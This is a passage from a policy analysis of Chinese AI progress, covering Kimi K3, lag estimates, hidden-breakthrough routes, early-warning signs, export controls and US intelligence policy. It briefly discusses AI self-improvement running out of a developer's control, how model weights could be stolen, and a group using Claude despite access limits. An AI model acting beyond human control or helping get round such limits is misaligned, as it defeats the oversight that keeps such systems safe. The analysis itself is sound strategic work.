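Axios reported that American policymakers "took comfort" in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Fedasiuk called a lag of six to eight months the "conventional wisdom". Neither report names an official who had based a plan on these estimates, so there is little evidence that they were a settled belief inside government.

The lag estimates were less dangerous than Israel's conception of 1973, because testers updated them whenever an important model came out. They were also not far off, since K3 was 4.4 months behind by Epoch's index, a month or two below the comfortable range but within the four to 14 months that Epoch had already recorded.

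It was a mistake to treat the average lag as a guarantee, because a lag that averages seven months and has been as short as four will sometimes be about four. CAISI's eight-month figure also came from DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which was not the best Chinese model on Epoch's index even in the week of its release. Moonshot's K2.6, released four days earlier, scored higher and was about five months behind. An official who wanted to know how soon a Chinese company might match an American model should have watched the fastest Chinese company, even though DeepSeek was more famous.

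Beliefs about compute were closer to a conception. About a week before K3, SemiAnalysis had written that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. That argument resembled Aman's reasoning about Egypt's lack of bombers. K3 did not refute it, because the model fell short of the frontier. Moonshot may also have had more chips than the rules allowed, since Axios reports that Chinese companies have smuggled in restricted Nvidia hardware through extensive networks.

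Still, K3 did not fit the theory well. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, observed that R1 had shown a Chinese company moving quickly to a new kind of model, whereas K3 came from steady work on the known ingredients of a bigger and better one. A shortage of chips should hurt that kind of work most, yet Moonshot, with around 300 employees, came closer to the frontier than the theory would suggest.

### Was K3 a strategic surprise?

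The answers to the five questions are similar for K3 and R1, though the evidence for K3 is better on some points. CAISI's spring estimate of an eight-month lag is the closest thing on record to an official expectation. If that lag had held, a Chinese model as good as the leading American models of February and March would have arrived in October or November. K3 arrived in July, about three months early, a far smaller error than the one in predicting the Soviet atomic bomb.

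Many signals preceded Kimi K3. In November 2025 CAISI found that Moonshot's K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release. The same evaluation was also reassuring, because K2 Thinking was only a modest improvement on an older DeepSeek model and few people had downloaded it. In April 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was close. "The timeline is not years, it is months," it wrote, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). This was strategic warning about AI in general, and it did not indicate which company would release what.

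Simple extrapolation would have predicted about half of K3's improvement. On Epoch's index, Moonshot's models rose from 140.6 in July 2025 to 151.0 in April 2026. Extending that trend to mid-July 2026 would have given a score of about 154, which was three points too low. It would still have shown that Moonshot was about to pass every other Chinese developer.

K3 changed expectations about the balance of power more than it changed the balance itself, as Sputnik had. It made it harder for American companies to maintain their prices and gave anyone access to a stronger hacking tool, but the best American models remained well ahead at breaking into networks. In the first weeks, Washington responded with threats and with arguments it was already making. K3 did not clearly require more than a revised estimate of China's lag and some attention to misuse of the model's weights.

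Moonshot's intent is unclear but was probably commercial. It released K3 just before the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, where President Xi Jinping was to speak, so it may have chosen the date for effect. But it also published its test results and admitted that two American models were better, which a company trying to catch a foreign government off guard would hardly have done. K3 was a small surprise in its timing and does not meet the strict definition of a strategic surprise.

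### The gap since July

Two other Chinese developers came close to K3 within a month. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, released on 2 August, scored 156.4 on Epoch's index, within a point of K3. An updated DeepSeek V4 Pro followed on 13 August with 155.2, six points above the April version. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6 on 24 July, slightly below Fable 5's 162.5, so the top score on the index had not changed since June. In mid-August the gap between the best American and Chinese models was still about 5 points.

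Those scores date from 1 September and exclude GPT-6, which OpenAI has since released, so they cannot establish the size of the gap in December 2026. Estimates of the lag also become misleading quickly. If K3 were still the best Chinese model on 5 December, the lag would have grown to nine months without any Chinese developer getting worse. One strong Chinese release could then immediately shorten it.

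Forecasts of the lag are even less certain. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, an Indian technology executive, told NDTV that the gap between open-weight and closed models had shrunk from 10 months to four and would soon disappear. scaling01 extended the trends on both indexes and found that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on Epoch's. Both indexes are reasonable measures, so a forecast extrapolated from either is a poor basis for policy.

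The usual estimate of lag measures how long ago the leader was as good as the follower is today. A government that wants to know how long an advantage will last also needs the forward-looking lag, which is the time the follower will need to match today's leader. scaling01 estimated it for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April. If its trend held, Moonshot would match that model around 23 December 2026, 8.6 months after the announcement, with a likely range from early November to late February. For Chinese developers as a group, the estimate was 11 months. Both figures are about twice K3's backward-looking lag, so a reader who takes "four or five months behind" to mean "level in four or five months" will expect China to catch up much sooner than these estimates suggest.

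## Could a rival reach a decisive AI breakthrough unseen?

DeepSeek released R1 and Moonshot released K3 for anyone to use, but a state that expected AI to give it military power might say nothing. It would cause the gravest kind of surprise only if it hid a breakthrough and also turned it into an advantage that other states could not soon cancel. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes experts who expect such an advantage to be decisive, meaning large enough for one state to dominate all others.

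There is no public evidence that a rival state has secretly made a decisive AI breakthrough. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), writing from the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine US military superiority. They warned against taking comfort from this, because a country would keep such a discovery secret. Outsiders would hear nothing whether or not a well-hidden breakthrough existed, so silence is only weak evidence against one and no evidence for one. It is more useful to ask what a hidden project would need and what it could not hide.

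### Five routes to a hidden breakthrough

The times in the last column are rough judgements, because no known case exists to measure.

| Route | What it needs | What outsiders could observe | How long it could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large training run | A huge number of advanced chips and the power to run them | Construction, power supply, cooling, chip purchases | The data centre: hardly at all. The purpose of the run: months |
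| Algorithmic advance | A few excellent researchers and chips for experiments | Very little, unless someone publishes or talks | Months, perhaps a year or two |
| Different research path | Years of steady funding | Papers, laboratories, prototypes | Years, if foreign analysts are looking elsewhere |
| Strong model kept for internal use | A developer willing to give up sales | Heavy chip use with no matching product, leaks | Months, or longer under state control |
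| Stolen model weights | A way into a developer's network, and chips to run the model | Traces of the intrusion | Indefinitely, if the victim misses the theft |

A breakthrough that depends on a very large training run is the hardest kind to hide. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that compute is the main driver of AI performance, so a rival trying to leap ahead through scale alone would need an enormous data centre. They say satellites can easily find undeclared data centres. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and could push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

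Satellite photographs do not show what a data centre's chips are doing. Identical buildings could be used to serve a popular chatbot or to train a secret model. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 took about two months, so a run could start and finish between two foreign assessments. The best place to hide one is therefore probably a well-known commercial data centre.

An algorithmic advance leaves far fewer traces, but it would have to be large. Better methods multiply the value of the chips a developer has:

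effective compute = compute × efficiency of the methods

A developer with a quarter of its rival's compute needs methods four times as efficient to match it. By Amodei's rough estimate, the field gains about that much each year from better methods and hardware together. A secret fourfold gain is therefore plausible, but the developer would need several such gains to pull far ahead. Its rivals are also working on the same problems and may find the same methods.

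Generous and colleagues worry that AI will make secret discoveries much cheaper. Their example is a faster way to factor large numbers, which would break much of today's encryption. A team of six mathematicians might cost a million dollars for each long-shot idea. AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars, or well under a dollar each, so an AI's idea would be worth testing even if it were a million times less likely to succeed. This works only where answers are cheap to check, as with factoring. Checking a new way to train frontier models means training one, which is expensive and uses chips that outsiders might notice.

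Analysts could miss a different research path even if nobody hid it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has documented Chinese work on brain-inspired AI, which borrows from how brains process information, and on embodied AI, which learns by acting in the physical world, often through robots. Embodied AI is no secret in China. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that it was one of two main subjects of the AI governance framework that China's internet regulator issued in September 2026. Yet most estimates of China's lag compare chatbots and coding agents, so analysts would learn very little from them about progress in robots. This is another example of the streetlight effect that Bar describes. However, most unorthodox research programmes fail, and foreign experts have many chances to notice one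 that takes years.

Keeping a strong model for internal use requires no new science. Anthropic came close to this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April but made available only to selected organisations to find and fix security flaws, according to Reuters' *OpenAI GPT-5.4-Cyber Joins Anthropic Mythos in AI Cybersecurity Space* (2026). The model had found "thousands" of major flaws in operating systems, web browsers and other software. If Anthropic had kept quiet, foreign governments could have judged its progress only by its older models. Estimates of China's lag have the same weakness because they use the models Chinese companies choose to release.

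A company that earns its revenue by selling access to its models loses money by keeping a breakthrough secret, and the longer it does so, the more time employees have to talk. A government could prolong the secrecy by paying the company and restricting its staff, but the company's sudden silence would be noticeable.

Stealing a model's weights avoids the need for a training run. A model the size of K3, stored at one byte per parameter, fills 2.8 terabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection could transfer in a little over six hours. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that a single unknown flaw in Slack, an office messaging program, or in the iPhone is enough to spy on most AI companies. But reading employees' messages is much easier than copying weights, and developers are adding protection. OpenAI introduced stricter isolation for GPT-6 Astra and encrypts its checkpoints, the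 saved copies of a model, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Stealing a model can help a rival catch up with its victim but not put it ahead, and the stolen copy becomes outdated as the victim improves its models. The theft could still cause a serious surprise, because the victim's government would keep planning around a lead that no longer existed.

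### The wonder-weapon argument

The case for alarm is that some advances in AI could be so powerful that a few months of secrecy would be enough to give a rival a decisive lead. Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research organisation, made this argument to a US Senate subcommittee in March 2025, drawing on a paper he and Joel Predd had published the month before. His testimony concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked what Washington would do if a laboratory announced a model equal to a million top programmers.

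The first of Mitre's five problems is the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon" that gives its owner a large first-mover advantage. His example is a "splendid first cyber strike", in which an AI finds and exploits so many flaws in an enemy's defences that the enemy cannot retaliate with a cyberattack. Mitre called AGI plausible but did not claim that such a weapon was likely.

Hendrycks and colleagues think AI might let a state subdue its enemies without touching their nuclear forces, for example by wrecking their power and water systems. In a worse case, AI could remove an enemy's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, either by revealing the position of every missile submarine and mobile launcher or by making missile defence work. They call this outcome a "strategic monopoly".

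They also describe how a small lead might become a huge one. A developer whose AI could do research as well as the best scientists might run 10,000 copies, each working 100 times as fast as a person. These copies would design better AI, which would do better research. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, they write, a decade of development would take a year.

The same figure shows why secrecy matters so much to the argument. Suppose that a Chinese laboratory is seven months behind and secretly starts working at ten times the ordinary pace, while its American rivals continue as before. It would catch up in a little over three weeks, so even an accurate estimate of its lag would soon be out of date. After three months it would have made 30 months of progress while the Americans made three, putting it 20 months ahead.

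The tenfold speedup is an assumption. Ten thousand artificial researchers would have to share the available chips for their experiments, and Chinese developers have fewer chips than American ones. Amadori and colleagues report that believers expect AI to ease such shortages, perhaps by speeding up the design and production of chips. But even if chips are designed faster, factories still have to be built to make them, so a rival short of chips seems poorly placed to make this kind of leap. Hendrycks and colleagues also think that a developer who let such a process run at full speed would probably lose control of it, in which case no state would have the advantage.

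### Why a breakthrough might not be decisive

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, the political scientist Weisiger (2025) draws on the study of war to answer the wonder-weapon argument. He takes no position on whether AGI is coming and asks what a state could do with it. He mainly argues that nuclear weapons would still deter attacks on a great power's core interests, because they are easier to hide than to find and even one that got through could do intolerable harm.

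Some arithmetic supports him. Imagine that a state has 100 hidden launchers and that an attacker's AI gives a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the probability of destroying all of them is:

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

The attacker would face a 63% chance that at least one launcher survived. Missile defence might stop the missiles from any surviving launchers, but two untested systems would then have to work on the first day. Hendrycks and colleagues dispute the premise that hiding launchers will stay easier than finding them, and specialists are divided. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues disagree over whether AGI would change the nuclear balance or mainly give more people the power to destroy.

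In conventional war, Weisiger expects opponents to adapt. When drones became important in Ukraine, both sides answered with jamming and simple netting. Firepower would also destroy AI-controlled weapons quickly, so an army could use them only as fast as its factories replaced them. A laboratory could hide a clever model much more easily than its government could hide the factories and training that an army needs to use it. In discussing his second problem, Mitre also cites historical evidence that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it first.

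Large secret projects also leak. Soviet spies reported on the American atomic bomb while it was still being built. More recently, according to Martin, leaked technical documents appeared to describe a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure. Rehearsing on a copy of an enemy's network would give a state more confidence in an untried cyberweapon without revealing it to the enemy, so the difficulty of testing such weapons in secret offers less reassurance.

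Chinese policy gives some reason to doubt that Beijing is relying entirely on a secret breakthrough. In a September 2026 article on AI, translated by Cowhig (2026), Minister of State Security Chen Yixin wrote that China should "emphasize an application-oriented approach". Cowhig describes the government's AI Plus programme as a plan to spread AI through science, industry, consumer products, public services and government. This indicates where much of the official effort goes, but a public article would not mention a secret programme, and Chen also called AI a new arena of rivalry among major powers. If Mitre is right about adoption, China's progress in using AI could itself surprise a government that monitors only frontier development.

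These replies are weakest for cyberattacks, which need no factories. Weisiger accepts that AI could most plausibly outperform people by a wide margin in this area, but he replies that the most critical systems are air-gapped, or disconnected from outside networks, and that AI has no reliable way to reach them. Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment equipment, did cross an air gap, probably on a USB drive. But it was aimed at one site, and a splendid first strike would need to succeed at hundreds of sites at once.

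Events in 2026 suggest that a new hacking ability takes some months to have visible effects. In September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. By 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had observed "a marked rise" in attacks since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The attackers were exploiting old weaknesses, often with cheap open models. They were probably not the people a defence ministry fears most, because a state with a secret method would save it for a crisis.

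### How suddenly abilities can arrive

The strongest recent evidence of a sudden jump also comes from hacking. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete UK AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models had broken into it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from earlier in the year, had never succeeded.

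Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Conditions favoured the model, because the testers had switched off its safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave it a head start. All 12 attempts were against the same network, so they are better evidence about Zero Energy than about company networks in general.

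The result surprised even the testers, who had expected Zero Energy to hold out "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. These specialists had designed the test and were working openly with the developer. A foreign intelligence service watching a secretive laboratory would have much less information.

Another tester's report, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), found less even improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. Overall hacking ability rose sharply, but evasion scores barely differed, at 52% and 51%. GPT-6 Astra also failed to break into fully hardened targets, yet OpenAI gave it its highest cybersecurity rating, "Critical". OpenAI says a model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The two companies may mean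 different things by "hardened", so the rating alone is a poor guide to what the model could do to a well-defended power grid.

A sudden jump on a test can come from gradual improvement in the model. An attack on a network consists of many steps, and one failure can end it. Take a 32-step attack, like the one that testers set for K3, and assume that each step has the same chance of success and that the model gets one try at each:

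| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99.5% | 85% |

This example is simplified, since real models can retry and some steps are harder than others, but it shows how an observer who counts only completed attacks can see almost nothing until a breakthrough. Measuring success at each step would reveal the steady progress beforehand and give some warning.

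Other jumps come from new methods, and even careful measurement of the old trend doesn't predict them. Generous and colleagues give the example of predicting protein shapes. Between 1994 and 2016, accuracy on the most complex proteins rose from about 14% to 32%. At that pace, scientists would have waited until the 2070s for the accuracy that AlphaFold, an AI program from Google DeepMind, reached in 2020.

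### What a jump does to a lag in months

A lag in months is a useful measure only if each month of progress matters roughly equally. Suppose a follower is always six months behind. Until the leader can break into a well-defended network, the lag makes no difference to that kind of attack, because neither side can carry it out. Once the leader can, it has an important capability that the follower lacks, and the balance of power may shift even though the lag is still six months.

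A rival that scores zero on a hard test may be two years from passing it or one release away. In the July tests by UK AISI and CAISI, K3 scored zero for the most serious exploits. This established a gap in ability, but the gap can't be converted into months because a zero shows only that K3 was below the lowest level of skill the test could measure. Once both sides solve every task, the test can no longer show who is ahead.

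Analysts therefore need to estimate the lag for each ability that could change the balance of power, as well as the overall lag. Even those estimates would cover only the models available for testing. OpenAI gave outsiders some notice of a possible jump in cyber ability before it released the model. A state laboratory would have strong reasons to keep such a jump secret.

### The view from Beijing

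American companies have had the strongest known models throughout this period, so a hidden jump is at least as likely to surprise China as the United States. Chinese officials also have less evidence about rival models. American testers could download R1 and K3, whereas Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to organisations that it chose. Everyone else had to judge it by what Anthropic and its partners said. The model had found flaws in widely used software, some of which presumably also runs in China.

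Chen's September article shows how China's main intelligence ministry saw this. According to Martin, Chen named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He wrote that some countries and organisations could now find flaws in bulk, link them into a route of attack and carry out complex intrusions automatically, putting China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. He did not accuse anyone of using either model against China.

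The article is good evidence of concern but weaker evidence of surprise. It came out five months after Anthropic's announcement, and proving surprise would require an earlier Chinese forecast that the model proved wrong. Chen also had other purposes. The first of his six risks was the threat of AI-generated rumours to political security, and he used the article to criticise American export controls and "closed-source ecosystems". He did not mention China's own hacking. Days earlier, Anthropic had reported that a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates in Hunan, had used Claude, despite limits on access, to find several unknown flaws in a major security product.

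Beliefs about first-mover advantage could do harm even if they are wrong. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that an all-out race becomes dangerous when states expect the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting lead. Weisiger thinks governments will see little reason for secrecy or haste if they accept that the gains from being first are small. Chen quotes President Xi Jinping on the need to "firmly retain the initiative" in AI, which gives no indication that Beijing holds this view.

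## What could give early warning of a rival's AI breakthrough?

Six kinds of evidence might point to a coming Chinese AI breakthrough: papers, previews of new models, chip purchases, data centres, hiring, and sudden silence from a laboratory that used to publish. Nobody has measured how often a breakthrough follows each one, so any estimate of their false-alarm rates is a rough judgement.

### Papers and previews

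Papers and preprints (papers posted online before other scientists have reviewed them) show which methods a laboratory is trying and sometimes how much computing they require. A month before R1 came out, DeepSeek's report on V3 gave the chip time used for V3's final training run. A company can leave out its best ideas or exaggerate its results, but inventing results is risky because rivals will try to repeat the work. The bigger danger is that analysts will overlook the important paper among thousands. False alarms are very common, and Langan Riekhof and Lin note that many heavily publicized scientific breakthroughs fail independent testing.

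A preview of a working model is better evidence, because outsiders can test it on new problems. DeepSeek's preview of November 2024 was the best public sign that R1 was coming. But previews and releases are frequent. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable models. If each released four notable models or previews a year, an analyst who raised an alert for every one would have raised 42 in the 18 months between R1 and K3. Only two of those releases caused a shock, so there would have been about 20 false alarms for each.

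That rate is acceptable if an alert only means that a few engineers spend a day testing a model, though it would be intolerable if every alert meant a meeting at the White House. The American monitors who detected the Soviet atomic test in 1949 could tolerate 111 false alarms for the same reason. Previews fail to give warning only when a developer does not want to attract users, as in a secret military project.

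### Chips, power and people

Chip purchases indicate how large a model a rival could train, but specialists struggle to count chips even after a breakthrough. In The Cipher Brief's *Inside China's DeepSeek AI Miracle*, Chip Usher of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, cited reports that DeepSeek had used about 50,000 H800 chips. DeepSeek's own figure for V3's final training run was 2,048. Customs records miss both smuggled chips and those made in China. According to CNAS, GLM-5, a model that the Chinese company Zhipu released in February 2026, is compatible with chips from Huawei, China's leading chip designer. Chip purchases also often cause false alarms, because companies buy chips to serve more customers as well as to train models.

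Satellites can spot a huge data centre under construction, and heat or power use can show whether it is running. Smaller projects escape notice. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800 chips draw up to 700 watts each, so together they would have needed about 1.4 megawatts, or perhaps 3 megawatts with servers and cooling, which is less than many factories use. A new data centre can also be a false alarm, because it may only run existing models.

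Job advertisements and the movements of well-known researchers can reveal a change of direction, such as a chatbot company recruiting experts in robotics. A government can easily hide such a change by recruiting privately. Analysts can learn little from headcount, because Moonshot built K3 with around 300 employees, and fast-growing companies hire constantly whether or not they are close to a breakthrough.

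Some of the signs commentators found after R1 show how weak this kind of evidence can be. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief cited Chinese press reports of DeepSeek's "massive" office of 1,950 square metres. At ten square metres a person, that fits about 200 people, which is unremarkable for a technology company. The article also noted that Hangzhou, DeepSeek's home city, offered AI developers compute vouchers worth up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year. The vouchers were a good reason to watch Hangzhou, but they did not distinguish DeepSeek from other developers there.

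### When a laboratory goes quiet

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He guessed that they were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. He was right, and the case is a strong argument for treating a halt in publication as a warning sign.

Silence about research is a less reliable warning sign in AI, because companies often keep their methods secret for commercial reasons. In 2023, OpenAI sold access to GPT-4 but withheld its size and design, partly because of competition. A change in habits is more informative than secrecy, so silence from DeepSeek, which has usually explained its methods, would deserve more attention than silence from a company that has never published much. A government could also avoid raising suspicion by letting its scientists keep publishing minor results.

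If a laboratory went silent while using many chips and releasing no new product, that would be much stronger evidence of a breakthrough than silence alone. Even then, the laboratory might only have trained a disappointing model and decided not to release it.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) reports that the controls also cover chip design and large computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, says they would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. The ministry promised simpler licensing for open-source exports, and foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites,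 apps and programming interfaces.

The exemption protects outsiders' access to what is already public, but not necessarily to new models. A developer may need approval before putting an unreleased model's weights online. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. Beijing therefore seems willing to let leading companies keep releasing models, but it has also gained a chance to delay or refuse a release.

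China's draft export controls are strictest about the systems that foreign governments most want to understand. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on "national key sensitive data", and of agents that serve national defence or core government work. Companies would probably have published little about these systems anyway. Foreign analysts would lose more from limits on ordinary access. According to AsiaOne, Chinese authorities discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI (Zhipu's international name) in July whether to restrict overseas access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Under such limits, the next release like DeepSeek's November preview might be available only inside China.

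The proposed rules would also make a halt in releases harder to interpret, because the company might just be waiting for a licence. Public consultation closed on 15 November, and the final rules may differ from the draft.

### What R1 revealed about American intelligence

Before R1, several outside specialists had read DeepSeek's papers and tried its models, but there is no public evidence that officials drew on these specialists' knowledge. Usher guessed that American intelligence had not recognised how close the company was to a breakthrough. He had no access to secret reports and was judging from the reaction of markets and policymakers, which is weak evidence because policymakers sometimes overlook what analysts tell them. Still, no publicly known official forecast from 2024 predicted that a Chinese company would match OpenAI within months.

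American rules on spying may explain part of the gap. According to The Cipher Brief, intelligence officers must clear "onerous bureaucratic hurdles" before they approach people in American industry, because their agencies treat such contact as foreign intelligence collection. The article recommends loosening these rules. In late 2024, a few conversations with people who had tested the preview might have raised the alarm. But the rules also protect Americans from their own intelligence services, so a narrow exception for questions about foreign technology would be safer than a general one. Officials would need to consult independent researchers as well as companies, because OpenAI's briefing before R1 had not pointed to China.

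The article also proposes a Techno-Economic Intelligence Center, built from a small existing office under the director of national intelligence. The centre would plan what to collect, combine secret and public information, and handle relations with companies. The National Intelligence Council, which writes joint estimates for all the agencies, would brief Congress and the public every year on important technologies. A single office with clear responsibility would have found it harder to ignore DeepSeek. But if the centre became the only body assessing foreign technology, its mistakes could go unchallenged, as Aman's did in 1973.

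A different remedy is to have a government team build the best model it can using only the chips available to the rival. The Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory ran a similar test in the 1960s, asking young physicists with no access to nuclear secrets to design an atomic bomb. They produced a workable design in about three years. An AI version would be affordable if it cost close to what DeepSeek reported for V3. If an American team had matched V3 on H800s in early 2024, officials would have had good reason to doubt that export controls guaranteed a long lead. A failed attempt would have been much weaker evidence that the lead was safe, because Chinese engineers might have found a method the Americans missed.

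### What US policy now requires

Two presidential orders from June 2026 set out much of the current policy. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced a Biden administration memorandum, President Trump told the director of national intelligence to "prioritize the collection and analysis of foreign AI technologies" that threaten American security or competitiveness. This work covers chips, models, applications and foreign governments' AI policies. The secretary of state must develop a strategy for sharing the findings with allies.

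Trump also ordered officials to start setting up a reserve of AI experts from outside government by early October. The reserve could help close the gap that R1 exposed if it includes people who follow Chinese laboratories closely. The instruction to collect intelligence has no deadline, unlike many other tasks in the memorandum. The public text does not require anyone to issue a warning, though a classified annex may.

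The other order, Executive Order 14409, mainly concerns American companies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the order gave several agencies until 1 August to develop a voluntary framework for AI companies to disclose their models. Disclosure also matters for anticipating a foreign breakthrough, because officials cannot tell how far behind a rival is unless they know what American laboratories have already built.

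On 4 October Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026), an Associated Press report, lists the other members as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. Their announced aims are to keep America in the lead, protect the public and consult groups ranging from consumers to religious organisations. The report mentions no duty to warn of foreign breakthroughs.

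Clayton's two jobs could still make warnings more effective, since he oversees the collection of intelligence on foreign AI and can now raise the subject directly with the president. But they also give him a conflict of interest. An official responsible for keeping America ahead may delay reporting that it is falling behind, or exaggerate a threat to win support for his programme.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does the public testing. The administration's AI Action Plan also requires it to assess how widely people use foreign AI and where the international competition stands, according to NIST, its parent agency.

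### How quickly governments test new models

Official testing has become much faster since R1:

| Model | Release | First official results | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | About 8 months |
| R1-0528, an update | 28 May 2025 | 30 September 2025 | About 4 months |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | 30 September 2025 | About 6 weeks |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | About 5 weeks |
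| GLM-5.2 | Mid-June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | About 1 month |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 1 week |

The date for the K2 Thinking results comes from CNAS. NIST (2026) published the assessment of GLM-5.2 the day after K3 came out. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* described GLM-5.2 as a month old at the time.

Some of the improvement reflects narrower testing. CAISI tested the DeepSeek models in several fields, but UK AISI and CAISI tested only K3's hacking ability. They based its overall cyber score on a single benchmark, so that score is less certain than other models' scores. Publication can also take longer than the tests. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* dates the V4 tests to April 2026, the month of its release. Yet in June CNAS complained that the Commerce Department had published only three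 assessments of Chinese models, each weeks or months after the model's release and after analysts had finished their work.

CNAS wants the department to publish a national security assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release, and a report on China's AI industry twice a year. Three days is enough to run automated tests, but probably not to find out what experts can do with a model. An early finding of "no serious risk" could be falsely reassuring, so the first assessment would need to list what testers had not yet tried.

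Testing after release, however fast, can't give early warning of a breakthrough because the developer has already had the model for weeks or months, and testers never see a model that a state keeps to itself. Testers can sometimes give notice of how a capability will spread. The official results on K3 came four days before the date by which Moonshot had promised to release the weights. Results within 72 hours would have come eight days before that date.

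Repeated tests can also show where AI capabilities are heading. CNAS argues that governments should measure what Chinese models can do, not only how far they trail American ones, because a model that can run a cyberattack by itself is dangerous even if an American model is better. An agency could decide in advance which abilities would require action and track how close each new model comes to them. This would give some strategic warning, though a secret project or a new method could still produce a breakthrough that the trend didn't predict.

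### How forecasters did

Outside forecasters were often right about the direction of Chinese AI but vague or wrong about who would advance and when. Before DeepSeek released R1, Jack Clark and the analysts at ChinaTalk recognised the company's promise but did not predict a date. OpenAI got the timing roughly right but expected a different competitor. Evidently before R1 came out, the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, predicted that an open-source model would surpass OpenAI's o1 on a range of reasoning tests. It did not mention that the model might be Chinese, which was what shocked Washington. R1 largely fulfilled the prediction. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* reports that R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition against 79.2% for o1 and beat it by similarly narrow margins on two other tests, though o1 kept an edge elsewhere.

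Before K3's release, State of AI predicted that a Chinese laboratory would take first place on a major leaderboard, and judged that China was about one release cycle away. K3 then ranked first in front-end web development. State of AI had already said that such narrow wins would not count, so the result supports the forecast without fulfilling it. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag and SemiAnalysis's claim that Chinese laboratories had too little compute both suggested slower progress.

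These few cases are a poor basis for ranking forecasters, especially since people remember the predictions that came true. An agency could keep a better record by asking for probabilities and dates, then scoring each answer with the Brier score:

score = (stated probability − outcome)²

Forecasts can be scored by squaring the difference between the probability given and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose that in April 2026 one analyst gave a 60% chance, and another 20%, that a new Chinese model would come within four and a half months of the frontier on Epoch AI's index by the end of July. The Chinese model K3 was 4.4 months behind at its release, so the first analyst would score (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and the second (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. One result could be luck, but the average scores over fifty such questions would be a fair guide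 to which analyst officials should believe.

### Who gains from an alarm

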